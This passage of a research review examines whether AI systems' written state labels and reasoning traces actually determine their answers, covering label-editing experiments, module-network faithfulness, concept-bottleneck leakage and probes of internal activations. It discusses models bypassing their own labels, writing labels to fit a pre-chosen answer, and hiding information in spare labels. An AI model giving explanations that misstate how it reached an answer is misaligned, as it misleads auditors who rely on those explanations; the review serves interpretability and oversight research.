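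Supplying the appearances raised average accuracy by 54.6 points from a baseline of 42.6%. Supplying the codebook lowered it by 6 points, but the scoring required a final line in a set format, which Claude Sonnet 5 followed in only 50.0% of its responses when it had the codebook text, down from 88.9%. When format was ignored, the codebook made almost no difference, so this does not appear to be another case of gold labels confusing a model. With both texts, all three models got every item right. This design is more convincing than a single substitution because it tests each repair alone and in combination, and because the gold appearances did not contain the answer.

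### Right states, wrong decisions

Several recent tests found the pattern in the second row of the TRIP table, where a system has the right facts but doesn't use them properly. In *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a benchmark for smart-home agents, perfect information about where people were, which way they faced and where sounds came from raised one model's goal accuracy only from 47.1% to 51.1%, so better sensors would have prevented few of its failures. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) also traced most failures of four models on a stock-management task to how they acted on the situation, rather than how they estimated it.

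Dai and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs that showed several cars. Five models almost always gave a single answer. When the prompt told them to list the cars first, four of the five still gave a single answer between 49% and 85% of the time, often after listing several cars. Marking the cars on the picture barely helped most models. The models did better when they were also given a procedure for inspecting the candidates, judging whether more than one fit, and then deciding. Every model then gave a single answer at most 12% of the time, and they still answered normally when there was only one car.

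A developer without gold labels can try substituting the model's own description for the original input. *DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models describe a chemistry or biology diagram, then answer a question from the description alone. If a model does better this way than with the diagram, it had extracted the facts it needed but failed to use them. All 15 open models did better, by an average of 7.8 points in chemistry and 5.7 in biology. The three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) gained less than a point. Part of the open models' gain may have come from working through the problem while writing the description.

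### Did the diagnosis lead to a repair?

Bourigault tried three ways of using the verifier's categories to improve the traces. The simplest was to show a model its errors and let it revise once, which raised the share of valid traces by 2 to 4 points. In the second, a model wrote eight traces for each problem and the verifier picked the best one. This method, called reranking, raised the share by 4 to 7 points for six of the models and by 3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because the verifier also scored the traces it picked, some of the gain may come from traces with errors it can't detect.

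The third was preference training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Bourigault made 3,200 pairs, each with a valid trace and a copy containing one deliberate error, such as a reversed force or a wrong unit. Training on part of this set taught the model to prefer the valid version. The share of right answers that had invalid traces fell from 42% to 25%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 42% to 44%.

The trained model preferred the valid trace in 79% of pairs with kinds of error it had not seen in training, and in 71% of pairs where the original model had made the error itself. Real mistakes are more complicated than a single reversed force, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the trained model's performance in use.

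These results show that checkable traces can help improve a model, but not that finding the faulty step helped, because the training mixed many kinds of error instead of concentrating on the model's weakest step. The substitutions suggested that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's main weakness was predicting changes. A direct test would be to train one copy only on wrong changes and another only on wrong initial states, then see whether the first improved more.

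Dai and colleagues came closer to such a test. They compared a repair that marked the cars to aid perception with one that also guided the decision. For four of the five models, only the second repair worked well.

### What a faulty step leaves unexplained

In a working system, an early error affects everything after it. On *PCFBench* (2026), a benchmark for designing optical components, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.380 end to end when each step received gold results from the earlier steps, and 0.215 when each step received the model's own results. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping several candidate chains so that one early mistake need not spoil the result. It makes sense for a developer to start with the first wrong label, because correcting it may also fix later ones, though those may have separate causes.

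Even the first wrong label doesn't show why the system made the error. If a system outputs "powered = true" after Ann unplugs the telephone, it may have learned too little about plugs, misread the verb or treated the telephone as battery-powered. The first problem calls for more training examples about electricity, the second for a better language model and the third for a clearer definition of the label. Xu and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own result. Their gold appearances replaced several operations at once, from finding the right characters to keeping them in order, so the experiment narrowed down where the failure occurred but didn't identify which operation caused it.

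A wrong value can sometimes show where the reasoning went wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules of an invented physics and asked for predictions. Of the 60 predictions from the hardest world, none had the wrong direction of change, but 23 gave a ratio that could only have come from ordinary physics. The models had evidently used familiar formulas instead of the invented rules. A true-or-false label can't reveal this kind of mistake, because it has only one possible wrong value.

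Missing labels are even harder to interpret. *STOCKTAKE* uses a model's written explanation to judge whether the model has noticed something, but acknowledges that a model may keep track of a factor it never mentions. Similarly, a blank in a table of states could mean that the model missed the fact or that it left the fact out.

Most of the evidence on substitution in current models comes from tasks with images. Bourigault's evidence comes from textbook physics, where a program can check a force against an acceleration. Household stories involve few laws that a program could check this way. There appear to be no published results from replacing predicted states with gold states on TRIP, although its annotations would make the experiment easy to run. A developer could feed the gold states to the conflict detector and count how many of the previously missed conflicts it found.

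## Does the final answer depend on the labels shown?

A system that uses its labels and one that ignores them can produce the same correct labels and answers. Even a strong correlation between correct labels and correct answers over thousands of stories wouldn't show whether a system uses its labels, because a clearly written story makes both easier to get right.

Editing a label can show whether the answer depends on it, because the answer changes only if the system uses that label. Some designs make this experiment unnecessary. In CGLI, for example, the answer layer never receives the state labels. But in many systems the answer can draw on both the labels and the text, and only an experiment can show how much each contributes.

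### Modules that don't do their named jobs

A neural module network turns a sentence into a short program, then runs it with trained components called modules. To check whether "All the dogs are black" is true of a picture, one module finds the dogs, another keeps only the black ones, and a third counts each set. The program then compares the two counts. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the "find" module may not learn to find dogs, even though the steps look like an explanation of the answer.

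Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do the jobs they are named after. Given a picture of two dogs, one of them not black, a basic network correctly judged a sentence about them to be false. But its "find" module missed one of the dogs because it was also doing some of the filtering meant for another module.

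They measured what they call module-wise faithfulness by comparing each module's output with what people had marked as correct. That comparison measures whether the outputs are correct. The answer does depend on the outputs, because the program makes each module work on the previous one's output. But the outputs may not mean what their names suggest, and if they don't, an inspector who edits the list of dogs can't predict the effect.

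The visual experiment used NLVR2, a benchmark in which a system judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, so mistakes in writing the program could not affect the results. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. The table compares networks with different counting modules and training. The F1 score measures how closely the module outputs matched the annotators' boxes.

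| Network | Accuracy | Module outputs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Light counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Light counter, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Light counter, extra training for "find" and "filter" | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Light counter, isolated words and extra training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate network had by far the worst module outputs. Its counter received the objects' visual features as well as the earlier modules' selections, so it could learn to recognise black dogs itself. Once it did, training did little to improve the earlier modules, because the final count was right without them.

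A counter that only adds up probabilities can't learn to do another module's task, so if the total is wrong, training has to correct the modules that supplied the probabilities. But this counter counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts 20 boxes that each have a 5% chance of containing a dog as one dog. The light counter, which has fewer than 300 parameters, learns to avoid these mistakes without receiving the visual features.

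One module can also do another's work because language models represent each word in light of its neighbours. The numbers for "car" in "red car" may already include the colour, so "find" may return only red cars. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by blanking out the words that a module was not supposed to use. They also trained "find" and "filter" beforehand on a separate collection of pictures with labelled objects. Together these changes raised the F1 from 0.28 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The new F1 was still well below 0.89, the highest possible with the boxes available to the network. The improved network was good at finding dogs (0.71) but nearly always failed to find safety pins (0.05).

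A second experiment used DROP, the benchmark of questions that require arithmetic over a passage. Here the module score is a loss, so lower is better. Rewarding some modules for correct outputs as well as final answers reduced the loss from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing raised the loss from 6.5 to 8.4. Without a module to pick the longest touchdown, for example, the "find" module has to pick it instead of listing all the touchdowns.

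The researchers also tried a module that could skip the program and extract an answer directly from the passage. In networks trained without example programs, removing it improved the module loss from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

The evidence is mixed on whether networks generalise better to unfamiliar questions when each module does its own job. On NLVR2, the network with the worst module outputs tended to generalise best. On DROP, rewarding correct module outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums.

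These networks are old and small, but the same problem can arise in any pipeline with a powerful last step. The TRIP baseline's conflict detector receives the sentence embeddings as well as the state predictions, much as the flexible counter receives the visual features.

### Editing the labels and asking again

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a language model's final answer depends on the labels. It uses four benchmarks where a fixed rule computes the answer from the labels, so any edit to the labels implies exactly one answer, which can be compared with the model's.

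| Benchmark | Task | Labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | Checklist of true or false items | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Judge a factual claim | Yes or no answers to smaller questions | 178 |
| TabFact | Judge a statement about a table | A formal query | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a program returns | Values of variables at each step | 788 |

None of these is a test of everyday commonsense, and there appears to be no published experiment of this kind on TRIP.

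The 12 open models came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model first wrote its labels and an answer. The researchers then edited the labels, placed them at the start of the model's response as if the model had written them, and had it complete only the answer. The prompt still included the original question.

The researchers corrected the model's own labels when they were wrong, replacing them with the gold labels. If the labels were already right, the researchers made a counterfactual edit, changing a label so that the rule implied a different answer. For example, if a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, a correct trace for the input 3 shows an intermediate value of 4, and the program returns 8. If the researchers change the 4 to 7, a model that relies on the trace should answer 14.

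The study uses two scores:

F_ID = (1/N) · Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) · Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ*]

N is the number of examples, m is the set of labels, y is the model's answer and C is the rule. A star marks the edited labels and the answer the model gives after seeing them. 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Somov and colleagues call both scores faithfulness, but F_ID measures only consistency, meaning whether the labels and answer agree before any edit. F_Strong also requires them to agree after the edit.

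One RiceChem question asks students to explain why each further electron is harder to remove from silicon. The grade should be the number of checklist items marked true, out of eight. For one student, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a 7. When the researchers changed one of them to false, it gave a 6. For another student, it marked four items true but gave a 6. (The paper says this checklist supports a 6, but by its own rule the grade should be 4.) After the researchers corrected the labels to match the gold checklist, which has only two true items, the model gave a 2. The table adds an invented third student, whose grade the model leaves unchanged.

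| Student | Implied grade | Model's grade | Implied after edit | Model's grade after edit | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | Both scores |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Third (invented) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | F_ID |

For these three students, F_ID is 67% and F_Strong is 33%. The second student counts towards neither score because the model's first grade did not match its own checklist, even though the model followed the correction.

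Somov and colleagues report average gaps between the two scores of around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks. The averages below, calculated from the individual scores of all 12 models, give gaps of 18 to 24 points. The last column, F_Strong divided by F_ID, is the share of initially consistent cases that stayed consistent after the edit.

| Benchmark | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap | Still consistent |
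|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 46% | 18 points | 72% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 46% | 24 points | 65% |
| TabFact | 29% | 22% | 7 points | 75% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 23% | 24 points | 49% |

TabFact's small gap is misleading because the models' answers rarely agreed with their own queries before the edit, so there was little agreement to lose. About a quarter of that agreement disappeared after the edit, roughly the same share as on RiceChem.

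A gap between F_ID and F_Strong doesn't prove that a model took its answer from the text, either. On a benchmark with two possible answers, a model that answered at random would score 50% on F_ID and 25% on F_Strong. Conversely, a model that ignores a correction can still pass, because the correction sometimes leaves the implied answer unchanged. The models clearly responded to many of the edits, and Somov and colleagues conclude that the labels influence the answer but don't reliably determine it.

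The best evidence that models bypass their labels comes from CRUXEval. Qwen-3 32B fell from 66% to 24%, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 74% to 16%. These were also the two most accurate models on that benchmark, and a model that can work out a program's output directly doesn't need the trace. On RiceChem, where the grade is a count of the checklist items, the strongest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. More capable models seem to follow their labels better when they need them, and to depend on them less when they can answer without them.

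The models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues take this to mean that editing labels disrupts a right answer more reliably than it repairs a wrong one. But corrections apply only to examples where the model got the labels wrong. Those examples are probably harder, which may explain some of the difference.

It's also unclear whether a model should follow a false label. If the trace shows 7 where the program plainly produces 4, and the model still gives the correct final answer of 8, the user has the right answer, but an auditor has evidence that the model didn't get it from the trace.

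### Can instructions or training make the labels count?

The standard prompt didn't mention that anyone might edit the labels, so a model could have treated the conflict as a mistake. Somov and colleagues therefore told the models to trust the labels over the original question. In the strongest version, they called the labels the "ultimate truth" and told the model that only compliance with them mattered.

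This raised average F_Strong by about 3 points on RiceChem and 6 on AVeriTeC, but the effect varied widely. On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 32B improved from 50% to 76%, while Qwen-3 8B fell from 31% to 21%. On TabFact, most models barely changed.

Preference training worked better. The researchers showed two models pairs of responses and trained them to prefer the response that followed the edited labels over the one that kept the original answer. The table gives the results for Qwen-3 8B before and after this training.

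| Benchmark | Accuracy | F_ID | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 30% → 30% | 63% → 86% | 52% → 73% |
| AVeriTeC | 63% → 92% | 72% → 93% | 31% → 29% |
| TabFact | 46% → 79% | 28% → 33% | 19% → 26% |
| CRUXEval | 46% → 59% | 55% → 60% | 30% → 37% |

The AVeriTeC row shows why the edit matters. After training, the model was right 92% of the time and its answers agreed with its checklists 93% of the time. But the answer agreed with the checklist both before and after the edit in only 29% of cases, slightly fewer than before training. An inspector who saw only the first two figures would probably have concluded that the model worked from the checklist.

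The other model, Llama-3.1 8B, gained 12 points on CRUXEval and no more than 3 points on the other benchmarks, although its CRUXEval results varied a great deal across repeated runs.

The study turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning and included no closed models, most of which don't let researchers rewrite the start of a response. It therefore doesn't show how today's strongest models would behave. The CRUXEval results are a reason not to assume that those models would depend more on their labels.

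### Letting a program compute the answer

A designer can also have a separate program work out the final answer from the model's labels. In another of Somov and colleagues' experiments, the model filled in the labels and passed them to a program that applied the rule. For RiceChem, the model passed on a list of true and false values, and the program counted the true ones.

Most of the gaps across the eight models tested were below 3 points. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble passing on the labels correctly. On RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B a gap of 18.

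The researchers infer that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, and that on CRUXEval the model also actively bypassed the labels. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the program removes both the need to apply the rule and the opportunity to answer directly. It tests only whether the model copies the edited labels into its request. This may not matter to a designer, since the program fixes both problems.

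It does have a cost, as the average accuracy of the 12 models shows:

| Benchmark | Model gives the answer | Program computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 28% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 59% | 50% |
| TabFact | 49% | 28% |
| CRUXEval | 40% | 30% |

On AVeriTeC, the 11 models tested without a checklist averaged 82%, compared with 61% when they had to fill one in first. Some of the losses may come from badly formed requests, but we would also expect a fall if the models had been getting right answers in spite of wrong labels.

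For TRIP, a program could reject whichever story has an effect that contradicts a later precondition. This would work for Ann's telephone, but not for implicit conflicts such as Tom's cold soup, which make up about half of the test stories. A program with perfect labels but no other rules would have to guess on the implicit conflicts, so its accuracy would be about 75%.

Even when the rule is complete, the program guarantees only that the answer follows from the labels. The model might choose an answer first and then write labels that lead to it. For example, a cue in the wording might lead it to choose Story B. It could then write "powered = true" after sentence 2, and the program would find no contradiction and might well return Story B. Changing the label would change the answer, so the system would pass every test of dependence described so far.

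That is still an improvement for the inspector, because if the rule is sound, a wrong answer requires a wrong or missing label, which somebody can look for. This holds whatever led the model to write the labels. The protection is weaker when a label requires judgement. For example, one RiceChem item is whether the student "correctly explains" a relationship, and a model biased towards high grades could mark it true without making an obvious mistake.

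Somov and colleagues don't test whether models choose labels to suit an answer. One test would be to tell a model, wrongly, that an expert prefers Story B, and see whether its label for the telephone changes. Limiting what the labelling step receives could also prevent the problem. The TRIP baseline labels one sentence at a time, and "Ann unplugged the telephone" appears in both stories, so the baseline can't adjust that label to favour either story.

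### What a label can carry besides its meaning

Designers of image classifiers have studied a related problem. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built systems that predict named features, called concepts, and compute the answer from those predictions alone. One used 10 clinical features, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Another used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species of bird.

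A doctor who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that feature and get a new grade. When the researchers simulated this by correcting two features per X-ray, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale. They also trained systems that predicted the features and the answer side by side, so editing the features could not change the answer. On the bird task, this design had an error rate of 16.2%, compared with 19.9% for the best bottleneck.

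Koh and colleagues trained the two halves of their bottleneck models either separately, using gold features for the second half, or together. Joint training gave the lowest error on birds, but it can shift the features away from their intended meaning. In one X-ray system whose training put little weight on predicting the features correctly, replacing them with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate, so the second half had evidently learned to use the feature values in some other way.

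Researchers call this information leakage. It happens more easily with soft labels, which are probabilities, than with hard labels, which the system rounds to yes or no. Suppose a system labels the telephone "powered = false" with a probability of 0.93 when other cues favour Story A, and 0.91 when they favour Story B. The inspector sees "false" both times, but the next module receives the probabilities and could base its choice on them.

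Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when nothing in the training encourages it. They trained a network to answer "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" on images of other handwritten digits, so the right answer was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, while the true labels would have given it only 50%. The probability for "is it a 4?" depends on how much the image resembles a 4, which is a clue to which digit it is.

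A missing label makes leakage more likely. In another of their tests, the system had to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but it had labels for only two of them. It scored 0.999 on a measure of how well it separated the cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while a network that received the two true labels scored 0.875. The system's two labels also carried information about the third number.

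Rounding the labels removes the most obvious way for them to carry unintended information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a moderate number of hard labels can also carry it. TRIP's end task is a choice between two stories, so a single spare true-or-false label can encode the answer. For example, a system could mark Ann's pencil as wet whenever it favoured Story A. Few inspectors would notice, since the pencil has nothing to do with the conflict.

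*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage doesn't directly affect performance, which makes it hard to detect from a system's scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the gold labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the images they are attached to, and then retraining the system. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. Accuracy fell to about chance for a bottleneck with hard labels, but a bottleneck that used continuous values remained almost as accurate as before.

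*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often needed for accuracy because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A classifier without a label for scales, for instance, will struggle to recognise reptiles. The paper proposes training systems to answer well when someone supplies the true values of all the concepts, so that corrections still work despite the leakage.

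This is a reasonable aim for a doctor who wants to correct a diagnosis, but it is less satisfactory for an auditor. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a system without leakage can't fully explain its answers. But its failures are at least informative. If the answer depended on who owned the telephone in a story, and no label recorded this, a system without leakage would have to guess, and the auditor could see that the labels didn't determine the answer. A leaky system might answer correctly while showing the same labels, and the auditor would have no sign that the deciding fact was missing.

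### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Several groups have built bottlenecks into systems that process text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes earlier systems that classify texts through concepts written in ordinary language, often suggested by another language model. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), the CB-LLM design adds an unlabelled path alongside the concepts to carry whatever they miss. Training is meant to remove concept-related information from that path, so that the model can't use it as a hidden copy of the labels.

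The largest example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model uses more than 33,000 named concepts, along with unnamed ones and a remainder. The score for each word it might write is exactly the sum of contributions from these three sources, so an inspector can see how much each concept added. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

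An exact sum doesn't prevent leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The system would report the concept's contribution correctly, and removing the concept would have the predicted effect, but its name would describe only part of what it encodes. To discourage this, they sometimes replace the predicted concepts with the gold ones during training, so the rest of the model can't rely on extra information in the predictions. They also penalise overlap between the named and unnamed concepts.

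Steerling's concepts are mostly topics and styles, such as Mediterranean cuisine or sarcasm. They apply to whole passages, so they would not record that a telephone lost power after sentence 2. No published test appears to measure leakage in a language model that predicts the states of objects in a story.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses text as the bottleneck. One part of the system describes an image in words, and a separately trained classifier picks a category from the description alone. Adding one relevant concept to the descriptions raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on images from the categories the system most often got wrong. The classifier therefore responds to the text, though the added concept came from the correct category, which gave the classifier a strong hint.

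### When the answer comes first

With the answer-first method that Zhang and colleagues used, the model chooses the story before it predicts the states, so editing the states can't change that choice. The states may still depend on the choice of sentences. In the fine-tuned version they must, because the system deletes all the other sentences first. In the prompted version, every sentence stays in view, so Zhang and colleagues looked at attention weights instead.

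When LLaMA's attention was on the conflicting sentences, it wrote the right states about 80% of the time with the answer-first prompt and 43% with separate prompts. When it wrote the right states, its attention had been on those sentences 98% of the time with the answer-first prompt and 35% with separate prompts. Attention shifted much less in the earlier step of choosing sentences, where LLaMA gave the implausible story 1.07 times as much attention as the plausible one with the answer-first prompt, up from 0.96 times with separate prompts.

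The paper calls the improved coherence a "direct result" of more faithful attention, but the figures show only a correlation, and an easy story could produce both good attention and good states. Espinosa Zarlenga notes strong evidence that attention weights don't generally reflect how a model reaches its decisions. A better test would replace the chosen sentences, for example by writing that sentences 3 and 5 conflict, and check whether the states that follow are about the pencil instead of the telephone's loss of power.

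### Auditing a commitment that wasn't the cause

A defender of answer-first explanation could accept all this and argue that it doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues define coherent reasoning as justifying a decision with valid evidence, and evidence can be valid whether or not it caused the decision. For example, a teacher might grade an essay on a first impression, then fill in and sign the rubric afterwards. The student can still challenge any item on the rubric, and the school can change the grade if the items don't support it.

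The argument works well for checking a single answer. If the system labels the telephone as having no power after sentence 2 and needing power in sentence 5, an inspector can confirm both labels and see that they rule out Story B. The answer is then justified even if a word cue produced it. This works only if the labels are enough to establish the answer and somebody rejects the answer when the labels fail to establish it. Having a program compute the answer from the labels is a strict way to enforce the second condition.

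The argument is much weaker for predicting what the system will do next. Suppose it picks Story A because sentences about hearing things usually appear in implausible stories. Its labels for Ann's telephone could all be correct. It would then reject a sensible story in which Ann hears the doorbell, and the inspector could not have predicted this from the earlier labels. The labels for the doorbell story might reveal the mistake, but only after the system had made it.

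Labels that don't affect the answer also don't help a developer repair the system. If the answer depends on a word cue instead, correcting how the system labels power would leave that cue in place. Before working on the labels, the developer would need to know that changing them changes the answer.

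## Do the reported states match what the model represents internally?

When a model writes "telephone: powered = false after sentence 2", the label is part of its output. For every word, each layer of the model's network also computes numbers called activations, which are not part of the output. Some of them may encode whether the telephone has power. If an inspector could read the state from the activations, a mismatch with the written label might show that the table of states is an inaccurate record of what the model computed.

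### Reading a state from activations

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. To build one for power, they would run the model on thousands of stories, save the activations at a chosen word, such as "telephone", and pair them with the correct labels. The simplest kind is linear:

P(state | h) = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W is a grid of weights and b is a list of constants. Training a probe adjusts only W and b, not the language model, because the purpose is to find out what the activations already contain. The state classifiers in the TRIP baseline have much the same form, but training them also changed the language model to improve the label predictions.

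Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed the language models BART and T5 using two sets of texts. Alchemy contains instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and the other set comes from the text-based game TextWorld. The table gives the share of entities whose state a method got entirely right, then the share of texts in which it got every entity right.

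| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% / 14.3% | 96.9% / 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% / 7.6% | 95.2% / 48.7% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% / 0.4% | 74.5% / 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% / 0.0% | 74.1% / 9.7% |
| Always choosing the most common final state | 32.4% / 0.0% | 81.8% / 1.8% |

The probes clearly beat the simple guesses, so the activations contained information about the states. But on Alchemy, even the better probe got every beaker right in only one text in seven. It was also unclear where the information was, because in TextWorld, reading an object's state from mentions of a different object was only one to three points worse than reading it from mentions of the object itself.

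### Readable and used

A probe may be able to read a state that the model doesn't use. For example, the activations at "telephone" might only record that "unplugged" came just before, and a probe can learn to turn that into "powered = false" even if no part of the model does.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them and checking how the output changes. Li and colleagues used two texts about the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker emptied and the other with the second emptied. They ran the model on the first text and replaced its activations for the second beaker with those from the other text. If the model used this information, it should have treated both beakers as empty and stopped writing instructions to pour from either. With T5, 75% of the instructions were consistent with two empty beakers after the swap, compared with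 38% and 29% for the two original texts. With BART, the figure was 58%, compared with 20% and 16%.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, got a less favourable result from BART's outputs. They gave it 100 Alchemy situations, and the next instruction it ranked highest was possible, given what was in the beakers, in 48% of them. Picking at random would have scored about 46%. BART either did not track the beakers' contents or did not use what it had tracked.

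The two results are compatible. The swap experiment used computer-generated instructions and a model fine-tuned on them, and it checked only whether the model avoided beakers that had just been emptied in the text. A model could pass that test without correctly tracking the other beakers. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained BART to write out the state as a separate task. After this training, BART's top-ranked instruction was possible 70% of the time, even though BART didn't write the state first.

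Tests of outputs can also make tracking look worse than it is. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to conversations, such as replacing watermelons with oranges, and asked models yes-or-no questions about them. A model passed a conversation only if it answered correctly for the original and every altered version. Two small open models had the best pass rate on the hand-written set, 49%. One of them, Phi-3.5-mini, was right about 79% of the originals and 74% of the altered versions, so the changes lowered its accuracy by only about four points. With roughly four altered versions per conversation, its pass rate would have been about 24% if its errors were independent, so the mistakes were concentrated in certain conversations. The strongest models tested were GPT-3.5 and open models of up to 16 billion parameters, so the results don't show how current models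 would do.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) give the clearest recent example of a readable fact that a model doesn't use. They gave Gemma-3-4B prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires the intermediate fact "Texas". They used a lens rather than a trained probe. A lens converts the activations at any word and layer into the words they favour. "Texas" was readable at "Dallas" and again at the final word, "is".

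They then replaced the part of the activations that stood for Texas with the equivalent for California. When they made such swaps at "Dallas" or the equivalent word, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of American cities. A similar test on countries succeeded in 98% of pairs. Swaps at the final word succeeded in at most 8% of the city pairs and 22% of the country pairs. On the Dallas question, the swap at the final word made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", so it still affected the answer, but the model no longer used the state to find a capital. A display of readable words would have shown "Texas" in both places. These results cover only one small model and questions that it answered correctly.

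### States that the model works out only when asked

Recent experiments on simpler tracking tasks suggest that models do not update each state as they read, even though a table with one row per sentence gives that impression.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts about objects in seven boxes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* A typical text lists what each box contains, adds instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". If the model kept a running record of where everything was, the activations at that last word should reveal it. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of each object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box named at the end were right almost 90% of the time (chance was 50%). The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same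 pattern. The activations after each instruction didn't reveal a reliable running record either.

A probe can fail because the information is absent or because it is stored in a form the probe can't read. Interventions in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) make it more likely that the information is absent. Oh and Demberg tested four Gemma and Llama models on texts in which two boxes swap contents. The models mostly kept the original pairings of boxes and objects, and applied the swap only when a question required it. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads, which move information between words, were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

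This differs from what the 2021 study found in BART and T5, probably in part because those models, like the T5-based breakpoint model, can use later sentences when representing earlier ones. In the newer models, the activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it.

Even a model that outputs the correct state after every step may not compute each state from the previous one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Some learned to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on:

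after layer l, position t holds the combined effect of the last 2^l shuffles

Three layers are enough to combine eight shuffles. Other models first computed whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar method to find the correct order. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. A table of these models' outputs would be correct in every row, but the models would not have used row 7 to produce row 8.

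The difference matters because a shortcut can give correct answers until the situation changes. Tang and colleagues found that when CodeLlama processed "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marked the jar as removed from every box, not just Box 2. Probes could read the removal at both "jar" and the box number, but only erasing it at "jar" brought the jar back into the model's answers. The shortcut caused no errors in the original dataset because each object was in only one box. The researchers then tested texts where it would cause errors, such as an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark corrected about 60% to 65% of these failures. Someone who saw only the correct tables from the original dataset would have had no reason to expect the problem.

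We don't know how far this applies to stories like Ann's, because moving a named object between boxes is different from inferring that a telephone has lost power. But if a model works in a similar way here, it may work out the loss of power only when it has to fill in the label, not when it reads "unplugged". The label would still be correct, and later steps could use it, but it would not show what the model had computed while reading the story.

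### When probes and stated answers disagree

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) comes closest to comparing a model's stated facts with the ones it represents internally. Its texts described two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Probes detected the names and attributes in the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Llama 2. A separate measure of similarity between activations then matched each attribute to a person, giving facts such as "Carol lives in Italy".

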